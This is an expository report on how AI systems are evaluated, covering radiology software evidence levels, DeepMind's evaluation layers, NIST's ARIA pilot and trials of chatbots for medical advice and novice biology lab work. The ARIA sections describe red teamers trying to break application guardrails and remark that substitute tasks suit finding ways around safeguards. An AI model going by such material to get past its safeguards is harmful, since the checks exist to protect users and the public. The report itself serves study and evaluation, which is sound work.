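Accuracy seems necessary because the benefit is zero if *d* is zero, but it is not sufficient because the benefit is also zero if *c* or *h* is zero, however good the detector is.

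But *d* depends on the radiologist and the software together, and level 2 measures the software alone. Murchison and colleagues ran Veye at a setting that produces about seven false marks per scan, and the radiologists using it still improved because they rejected nearly all of the false marks. Van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2021) point out in *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* that most detection products are not allowed to work alone, so the combined accuracy of radiologist and software is what matters. A poor score at level 2 is a warning, but a radiologist can sometimes make up for the software's errors.

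Level 2 also assumes there is a reliable right answer. Lijmer and colleagues note that there may be no accepted reference standard, or that the new test may be better than the old standard. In the Scottish study, the hospital originally reported 178 of the scans as free of nodules, but the panel found 71 nodules in those scans that were large enough to need follow-up. Anyone using the original reports as the reference standard would have counted the software's correct detections of those nodules as errors.

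Some benefits don't pass through *d*. Boverhof and colleagues recommend cost-minimisation analysis for software that is unlikely to improve patients' health but could save money. Such software could succeed at level 6 without any gain at level 5, as long as patients did no worse.

The formula also leaves out harm. If the software causes *f* false alarms per 1,000 scans and each does harm *k*, the net benefit is

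B = d × c × h − f × k.

A detector that finds nothing extra has a negative value, and if hospitals already use it, someone has to measure how negative. This happened with computer-aided detection for mammograms, which American insurers could reimburse from 2002. Sales rose quickly, but according to van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, studies in 2007 and 2015 showed that it did not improve detection in practice. Poor accuracy is a good reason to stop assessing a product that nobody has bought yet, but it makes a study of the effects on patients more urgent once the product is in use.

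Lijmer and colleagues compared 19 schemes for evaluating medical tests in steps and concluded that accuracy studies are "neither sufficient nor always necessary" for showing that a test helps patients. They also argue that followers have misread Fryback and Thornbury, who proposed their 1991 levels as a way to sort evidence by what it can establish, not as phases to complete in turn. A randomised trial of outcomes tests the whole chain from technical performance to patient benefit at once. If the trial shows no benefit, studies at the lower levels can help to find the weak link.

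### Whether accurate software helps patients

Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, object to treating accuracy as a stand-in for patient outcomes. In their example, a poor CT scan of the head of someone who may be bleeding into the brain is worth more than an excellent MRI scan of an ordinary sore back, which is unlikely to change the patient's treatment. Six radiology societies use a similar example in their 2020 statement, *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, and say that imaging starts to add value to care at level 4.

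*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial covering 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, a program called qXR alerted staff to suspicious images so that they could report those first. The typical report arrived in 34 hours instead of 47. Patients did not measurably benefit. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within what chance could produce.

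The software flagged some abnormality on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the reports, though faster, were still too slow to change what happened next in hospitals with little spare capacity for scans and appointments. In an earlier, smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Staff could see qXR's findings on every day of the 2026 trial, so it tested only the prioritisation and doesn't show whether the findings themselves help.

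Lee, Borah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis*, evaluated a different product, Virtual Nodule Clinic, in three American clinics. The software searches radiology reports for patients with nodules and scores each nodule's risk of cancer. The scoring had done well at level 3 in an earlier study with 12 specialists, where it raised from 82% to 89% the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen cancerous nodule as riskier than a randomly chosen benign one.

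In the clinics, new patients rose from 138 to 232 over matched periods, and patients who had a biopsy or surgery rose from 61 to 100. Diagnosed cancers rose from 37 to 48, which could be chance, and the median time to diagnosis barely changed. Among patients who had a procedure, those with benign nodules rose from 15 to 35, roughly in line with the extra procedures. The rise in their share, from 25% to 35%, could also be chance. The study had no control group, and the vendor helped design it and analyse the data. Still, the clearest effects were on the numbers of new patients and invasive procedures, and no one could have predicted either from an accuracy score.

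Lijmer and colleagues accept accuracy as evidence of benefit when the condition is well defined and has an effective treatment. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues would also stop at level 2 for software that replaces a radiologist's manual measurement, because further trials might only raise the software's price.

### Why the evidence stops at the lower levels

Part of the explanation is that the middle levels are hard to study. In the early 1970s, researchers at the University of Michigan wanted to measure how much an X-ray of the urinary tract changed doctors' treatment plans. They needed a plan written before the X-ray, but the doctors resisted writing one. Some products are also hard to test in outcome trials. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues mention programs that measure the volume of parts of the brain, a task several steps removed from any treatment. But these difficulties can't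 be the whole explanation, because they also cite two large studies of AI in breast screening, MASAI and PRAIM, as strong evidence from real use.

Another reason is that trials need far more scans than accuracy studies. Woznitza and colleagues calculated that they needed 265 cancers in each group to detect a 10-day improvement reliably. Only about 0.6% of these X-rays lead to a lung cancer diagnosis, so finding 530 cancers would take at least 88,000 X-rays, and they planned for 100,000. Collecting them took almost 18 months, during which the software could not change. An accuracy study like the Scottish one needs a few hundred old scans and three radiologists. A vendor that updates its product every year may reasonably doubt that the results of a long trial will still apply to the version it sells when the trial ends.

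The rules for market entry determine whether vendors must bear that cost. Van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues explain that American and European regulators check devices for risk of harm and leave vendors and buyers to assess added value. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on tests for infectious diseases, describes the same pattern in laboratory medicine, where companies' submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration concentrate on levels 1 and 2. That evidence may not satisfy the insurers who later have to pay for the tests.

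Under Europe's old rules, makers of the lowest-risk class of software could certify it themselves, and similar products sometimes ended up in different classes. The Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2021, requires more clinical evidence. The number of new radiology products fell from 44 in 2020 to 4 in 2022, although Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues think a crowded market contributed. The evidence companies submit remains confidential, so companies probably know more than the published papers report. The regulation was still new when the 2023 review ended, so it was too early to judge its effect on research.

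Market rules seem mostly to blame, because the cost of a study deters a vendor only where it can sell its software without one. Buyers can change that. In 2023 NICE, which advises the health service in England, found too little evidence to recommend lung-nodule software for people with symptoms of lung cancer, and limited it to research for that group. Its committee expected the software to find more nodules and potentially more cancers, but also to put more people under surveillance. The government had created a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics, and NICE expected hospitals that won money from it to help evaluate the software while using it. By contrast, Germany's 2024 regulation requires computer-assisted detection for every lung-screening scan, although none of the 60 studies in the 2026 review had measured how such software affects patients.

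## Google DeepMind's three evaluation layers and NIST's three-level pilot

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, divide the evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) into three layers. Unlike radiologists' levels of evidence, which have technical performance at the bottom, the layers have no order. The paper starts from safety engineering. Engineers used to assess each component of a process separately, which suited hazardous materials in a controlled plant. This method suits software badly because people use software in many ways, and harm can come from the combination of the software and how people use it.

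### What each layer examines

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including the training data, the filters and the outputs. Testers ask whether the system makes factual errors, repeats stereotypes or performs worse in some languages. They can also measure how much energy it uses.

At the human interaction layer, researchers study the people who use the system or see its outputs. They ask whether it does its job in a real setting such as a hospital, who it works well for, and whether using it changes people, for instance by making them rely on it too much. Some of these effects appear only after months of use. The layer also covers harm to the workers who label disturbing outputs.

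The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around the AI system. Some effects exist only at this scale. For example, if millions of people write with the same few models, their work may become more alike without any single user noticing. The layer can also cover a smaller setting, such as one clinic and the way it provides care.

A test can involve people and still belong to the capability layer. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), safety evaluations that collect human data typically use people to rate outputs. Google, for example, asked experts to judge its models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This tested the answers but not what a user could do with them. Controlled trials that measure users belong to the second layer.

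### Misinformation at all three layers

Misinformation is Weidinger and colleagues' most detailed example. At the capability layer, testers can check a model's statements against Wikipedia, or use TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to prompt models to repeat falsehoods common in human writing. But falsehood alone is a poor guide to harm, since a fake video of a cat scuba diving will mislead hardly anyone. Testers also need to judge how believable an output looks and whether it concerns something that matters, such as an election. Both are hard to score. Automated measures of realism can agree poorly with human judgement, and believability depends on who sees the output.

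Researchers study that last problem at the human interaction layer by showing people false content and measuring whether it deceives them or changes their views. Experiments can also reveal side effects of a remedy that researchers could not find by examining the outputs. For example, when platforms label some content as fake, people may find the unlabelled content more believable than before, which psychologists call the "implied truth effect".

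At the systemic layer, researchers might track a population's trust in the news or measure how much false synthetic content circulates. One study compared places with different levels of access to a generative AI system by their activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It examined the supply of human-written knowledge, which could shrink even if every answer from the AI were correct.

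An incident from May 2023 involved all three layers. An AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market dipped briefly. A capability test could have shown that the image generator produced convincing pictures of disasters. Whether journalists would believe one depended on how people judge such pictures, and the fall in share prices depended on how news travels between newsrooms and traders.

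### Whether the layers are independent

Weidinger and colleagues write that the layers are "not sequential or dependent on each other", and that evaluators can work on all three at once. They also describe feedback loops between the layers. For example, society influences what a model can do through the opinions of the people who label the data used to adapt it. Unequal performance among users may also be an early sign of unequal effects on society.

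The two statements are compatible because researchers can study two things separately even when those things affect each other. A psychologist can test whether people believe fabricated articles without waiting for a model's error rate, and an economist can study an earlier technology before the new one has any users.

The feedback causes trouble when someone combines the results. Suppose that a share *f* of a chatbot's answers are false and that users believe a share *b* of the false ones. The number of false beliefs per 1,000 answers is then

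B = 1,000 × f × b.

If *f* is 10% and *b* is 30% (all these figures are invented), the chatbot creates 30 false beliefs. The developer then halves the error rate to 5% and expects 15. But users who meet fewer errors may check less, and if they now believe half of the false answers, the number is 25. Both measurements were correct at the time, but improving the model made the user study out of date. The two studies can start in either order, but a large change to the model is a reason to repeat the user study.

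The same paper also qualifies the description of the layers as "not sequential." Researchers can forecast harm to society before a release, but they can measure it only once people have adopted the system. Evaluation at the third layer can therefore start as early as at the others, but its best evidence comes last. Because that evidence arrives after the decision to release, the layer can contribute only so much to that decision. Staged releases and pilot studies, which the paper lists among its methods for this layer, are a compromise because they expose some people to the system to learn how it would affect many.

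Weidinger and colleagues describe the timing problem as Collingridge's dilemma, in which early evaluation can influence a technology most but late evaluation is most accurate. They propose evaluating a system repeatedly, from planning until after its release.

They also divide the work among organisations. The developer of a model has the main responsibility for testing its capabilities, the company that builds an application on it is best placed to study users, and governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic effects. This division follows from who has the skills and access, but application companies hold the usage data that a study of systemic effects may need, so an outside group may depend on the company whose product it is studying.

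### Where the evaluations were in 2023, and a newer count

To see how much of this work existed, Weidinger and colleagues gathered every evaluation they and their reviewers knew of, up to October 10, 2023, that had been applied to a generative AI system. Most were at the capability layer, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three quarters of the evaluations assessed text, four assessed audio, and none assessed video.

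Even the better-covered subjects had gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17% covered associations between binary gender and occupation, and several benchmarks for discrimination tested only gender or skin colour.

When the survey was done, ChatGPT was less than a year old, so there had been little time to measure its effects on institutions. The survey also excluded studies of older technologies such as social media. The researchers suspect that developers' own announcements, which mostly reported capability tests, helped set the pattern too.

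*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and newer count but sorts the evidence differently. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It uses the two levels that Irene Solaiman and colleagues proposed in 2023. Base-level evaluations examine properties of a model that do not depend on where it is deployed. Evaluations of people and society examine effects after deployment, such as changes in trust, inequality or the concentration of authority.

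Reuel and colleagues counted only the base level, which covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of preparing data and moderating content. Developers' reporting on these was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly. But they cannot find out on their own what a developer pays its moderators or where its data came from, and developers said in interviews that they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulations required them. The count shows large gaps even in the part of the work that needs no users, but it cannot show whether studies of users and society are still rare.

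Solaiman's boundary is easier for a model developer to apply, because it identifies what the developer can report before anyone has built a product. But it groups one person's overreliance on a chatbot with a country's loss of trust in its newspapers, since both are effects on people and society. DeepMind's three layers separate these effects, which a researcher would study differently, the first with an experiment and the second with population surveys.

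Neither scheme bases its levels on the distinction between technical safety and social harm. Solaiman and colleagues place the working conditions of content moderators at the base level, and DeepMind's researchers place harm to data labellers at the human interaction layer. The DeepMind scheme splits environmental damage between two layers, with energy use at the capability layer and effects on local water supplies at the systemic layer.

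### Three ways of testing the same application

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a similar approach in practice through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) cite the DeepMind paper when criticising existing methods for neglecting how people act on an AI system's output. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, in November 2025, that five organisations had submitted seven applications to the pilot, all built on large language models.

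NIST tested applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer ran scripted prompts to confirm that an application did what its developer claimed. In red teaming, people tried to break its guardrails, the rules about what it should share or withhold. In field testing, people used the application for their own purposes and then answered a questionnaire.

The pilot's three levels cover only the first two of DeepMind's layers. Weidinger and colleagues treat adversarial testing mainly as a way to measure capabilities, so model testing and red teaming both belong largely to their first layer. Field testing belongs to the second. The pilot also asked red teamers how much effort an attack took. This question crosses from the first layer into the second, in a way the DeepMind paper anticipated, because it measures how hard the attack would be for a malicious user.

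Every application had to go through all three levels, whatever its results in model testing. NIST kept its own model testing short because the plan assumed that developers had already tested their applications as thoroughly as they would before a release. Some technical work therefore came before NIST's tests, and NIST did not observe it.

There were three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk:

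- In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away later episodes. This stood in for keeping back dangerous information, such as how to obtain biological materials.
- In Meal Planner, it had to respect diets and allergies. This stood in for systems that serve some groups worse than others.
- In Pathfinder, it had to plan a trip without inventing places or routes. This stood in for confident false statements in general.

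The scripts were brief. NIST (2025) lists three prompts for the TV scenario, all about the series *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore, and eight for the meal planner. The meal planner prompts are all about hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th, with complications such as a nut allergy, a $50 budget and a guest with coeliac disease.

Seven annotators then read 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations. When asked whether an application had broken a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in another 111 cases. Violations made up 29% of the clear answers. In a smaller set that NIST labels "calibrated", the figure was 18% (49 of 267). The two sets may cover different dialogues, but the gap is a reason not to treat either percentage as the applications' true violation rate.

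### How the scores combine

NIST turned the annotations and questionnaires into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published scores for three of the applications, one for each scenario.

| | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
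| Field testing: users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the method, which they call a measurement tree. Individual answers are the leaves. The evaluators first combine all the answers to one question, then combine the questions, keeping the annotators' judgements separate from the testers' own. The average of those two results is the score for a testing level. If M, T and F are the scores for model testing, red teaming and field testing, the overall score is the worst of them:

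R = max(M, T, F).

For the meal planner in model testing, the annotators' five questions scored 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, an average of 6.30. This level used a script and had no human user to question, so the annotators' average is also the level's score. In field testing, the annotators' 3.56 and the users' 2.03 average 2.80. Red teaming scored 3.39. The overall score is the highest of the three, 6.30.

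Taking the maximum is cautious because a good result at one level cannot offset a bad one at another. Red teaming determined the overall score for the travel planner, field testing for the TV application and model testing for the meal planner, so dropping any level would have lowered one of the three scores.

The drawback of this rule is that the overall score depends only on the worst level. The meal planner would still have scored 6.30 if people in the field test had found no faults with it, or twice as many. Its score depends on a short script, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high values behind it come from small samples. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said that a single number is often insufficient, which is the general reason for publishing the whole tree.

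Smaller choices, such as which average to use, also affect the scores. NIST mostly used the mean, but it used the median, or middle value, for the field testers' answers. The TV application's five user questions scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would have been about 3.46 instead of 4.29, and the overall score would have been 3.55, from red teaming.

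### Why two applications did so differently with people

The meal planner looked much worse in the scripted test than in the field, and the TV application looked worse in the field. The published scores for individual questions show that these gaps have different causes.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap in the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first can explain very little of the gap, because annotators also read the field dialogues and answered the same five questions about them as about the script. Their average fell from 6.30 for the script to 2.84 for the field dialogues, so the gap appears even without the users' answers.

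The dialogues themselves must have differed. One scripted prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", and several others were written as replies in a conversation, which could confuse an application that received each one separately. A person can also rephrase a question after getting a useless answer, which a script cannot do.

For the TV application, the annotators' average on the same five questions rose only from 2.29 to 2.88. Most of the increase to 4.29 came from questions that model testing had not included, and mostly from users' answers. When NIST asked users whether the application was helpful, complete and satisfying, the typical answer was at the midpoint of the scale. Field testing mainly added a new kind of evidence, about whether people found the answers useful.

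The annotators' extra questions also raised the score, and the one about low-value information looks unreliable. On that question, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Applications that do different jobs are unlikely to be that similar. The pilot had only 65 annotations in the whole category, from two annotators, so the scores may reflect how those two used the scale, or how NIST processed their answers, more than they reflect the applications.

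If an organisation had used the scripted test as a gate with a limit of, say, 5, it would have blocked a meal planner that users rated fairly well and approved a TV application that they were lukewarm about. This is a good reason not to rely on the scripted test alone, but it is weak evidence for any general rule. The user ratings came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

### Why the scores do not rank the applications

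NIST states that comparisons between the table's columns are not meaningful, because each column is a different application doing a different task. The meal planner comes last in the bottom row, but its score of 6.30 could mean a worse application, a harder task or a more awkward script, and the data can't show which. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates, so nobody knows how much they would change with other testers.

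The mathematics of the tree would make ranking difficult even without these problems. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and the same methods of combination have a partial order. One application ranks as less risky than another only if it scores no higher at every point of the tree. The TV application did better than the meal planner in model testing and worse in field testing, so neither would rank above the other under this rule, even if both had been meal planners.

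NIST also barred participants from advertising their involvement or making claims about performance, and its *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the tests for oversight or certification.

### What the pilot did not measure

The scores measure validity and reliability, meaning whether an application consistently met the requirements for its intended use. This is technical safety assessment that also draws on evidence from human users. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* had planned measurements for all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the agency's risk framework, including safety and the management of harmful bias, but the pilot scored only validity and reliability.

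The field test also ended before any harm could occur. NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal but did not follow up to see whether they cooked it or what happened. The pilot could record that a recipe containing nuts had broken a guardrail, but not whether anyone had an allergic reaction to it.

Users may not notice a problem. The TV application's users typically disagreed strongly that it had revealed spoilers, while annotators gave its guardrail violations a score of 3.26. Schwartz and colleagues had planned to measure such differences between what people saw and what they thought they saw. Someone who has not watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as a benefits claimant may not realise that an answer left out a payment. The two results are not quite comparable, because NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, while the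 questionnaire asked only about spoilers.

The construct validity of the harmless scenarios is open to question. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a substitute task removes the dangerous content but keeps the way people look for information. Such tasks are better for finding ways around a model's safeguards than for measuring risk. A trick that extracts the ending of a TV series might also extract dangerous information. But developers may train models specifically to refuse questions about biological weapons, and they have little reason to do the same for *Friends*. People who want a weapon will also have different skills and more patience than volunteers looking for spoilers.

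The meal planner is similarly weak as a test of unequal treatment. The plan was to check whether results differed between demographic groups, but 19 field testers are far too few to show this. Schwartz and colleagues expected that later rounds might involve several thousand people.

### What NIST published in 2026

On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* to help other organisations design their own evaluations. The manual sets out the components of an evaluation in the style of the pilot.

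NIST had published a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on August 7, and the public could comment on it until October 6. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Under the framework, an organisation first states its objectives and then assembles a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. Larry Marks, a risk consultant, lists the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026): "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate".

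Marks welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests because organisations tend to treat such lists as boxes to tick. He also notes the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. He suggests that managers ask what an evaluation did not test before they rely on its results.

This flexibility lets whoever sets the objectives decide whether the evaluation covers social harm. The draft's stated purpose includes "minimizing negative impacts", but an agency that listed only accuracy, speed and cost as objectives could presumably complete all four stages without interviewing anyone its system had refused. RADAR, the radiologists' rubric, has the same weakness at its final level.

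## Chatbots tested alone and tested with people, in medicine and biology

NIST's pilot had only 19 field testers, too few to show how well a chatbot's score when tested alone predicts what happens when people use it. Two larger randomised trials from February 2026 provide evidence on this question. One gave members of the public medical problems to solve, and the other had novices work in a biology laboratory. The chatbots in both trials had done very well on written tests, but the people using them did little or no better than people without them.

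### A trial of medical advice with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each person read one or two of ten invented scenarios and imagined being the patient, for example a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

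The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
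| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included one. The researchers found no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group in choosing the right course of action, and about 43% of answers were right. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error for this comparison is roughly six percentage points, so these chatbots did not help people much with the decision. Choosing between resting in bed and calling an ambulance matters more to a patient's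 safety than naming the illness, and the trial found neither a benefit nor a harm from chatbots on that choice.

### Where the conversations lost information

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations (the table's second row), compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Participants then included that condition in their final answer in at most half of those conversations.

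The first loss happened largely because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. People with real health questions also worry about leaving things out. Participants interviewed for *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) had to judge whether their wording was "good enough", and three of the 15 checked or borrowed terms from sources they trusted before typing.

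The models were sensitive to how users worded their messages. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed the replies to two participants who described the same bleed around the brain in similar messages. GPT-4o told the user who wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly to go to the emergency room, and it advised the other to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider a painkiller.

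The second loss came when participants had to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

Exam questions test neither step. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmark cases come with the relevant facts already selected, while a doctor in a clinic has to draw them out. It cites an old study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several scenarios a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%, and the two scores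 were largely uncorrelated.

One remedy is for the chatbot to question the user before it answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a version that did this for at least four turns. This design might recover much of the first loss, but some users may give up before the fourth question, and only a test with users can show whether they do.

### Newer models and other users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are more than two years old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people would benefit.

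Much of the 2026 research on newer models still tests them without members of the public. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, gave 50 written cases to six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and others with messages worded like a patient's, and found that the measured failure rate depends partly on how the tester asks the question. These studies are useful for finding faults, but like the first row of Bean and colleagues' results, they measure how chatbots perform alone.

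A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared a chatbot with a search engine. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025, which should be enough to detect effects the British trial would have missed.

Results also depend on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a sensible suggestion, so they may avoid both problems that members of the public had. But expertise does not guarantee a gain, as Bean and colleagues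 cite an earlier trial in which a model did not improve the reasoning of qualified doctors.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

While the worry in medicine is that people get too little help from a chatbot, the worry in biology is that someone with bad intentions might get too much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could have dangerous uses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had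 used a model.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) did so. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

Models of the same generation had done well on written tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite a test of practical virology problems on which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. In their own study, they gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, and those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the models alone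 often did better than the novices using them.

These results separate two explanations for the gap between a model's score and its usefulness. Zhang and colleagues found that novices get less out of a model than it can do alone, but they still benefit greatly when the work is on a screen. Most of that benefit seems to be lost in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that physical skills are easier to learn by watching, and both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, and only ten people did Zhang and colleagues' written tests.

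### What the laboratory result rules out

A trial can find "no significant difference" because the effect is small or because the trial could not have detected a large one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible both with models cutting success by three quarters and with the roughly twofold increase the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

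The trial does rule out a high success rate. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices with models would finish, or about 21 of the 77. Four did, which is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

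The estimate concerns average beginners, mostly undergraduates, using models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and it is weak evidence of what a determined person could do with models from late 2026.

### From a bad answer to expected harm

Both trials measured a step that lies between a model's output and any harm. One can write the whole chain as

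H = N × p × a × s,

where N is the number of uses, p is the chance that an output is bad, a is the chance that a person acts on it, and s is the severity of the harm if they do. Suppose that a million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, 2% get advice to wait when they should seek care, 25% follow the chatbot's advice, and following bad advice costs an average of half a day of extra illness. All these numbers are invented. The expected harm is then 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2,500 days.

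As with GOV.UK Chat, technical tests measure only p, and only for the messages that testers thought to write. N comes from the company's usage records, but a and s have to come from studies of people. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 63 people had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of them had followed the advice, and 12 had cross-checked it.

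Multiplying these averages can give the wrong result, because the terms may depend on each other. The table splits the same million uses into two groups, again with invented numbers.

| | Routine complaints | Emergencies | Average or total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bad answers (p) | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| People who follow the advice (a) | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| Days lost per bad answer followed (s) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
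| Expected days lost | 0 | 38,500 | 38,500 |

Every average is the same as in the first calculation, but the harm is 15 times as large because the bad answers go to the people who are most likely to follow them and would be harmed most by doing so. The averages can also overstate the harm, as they would if people with crushing chest pain called an ambulance whatever the chatbot advised.

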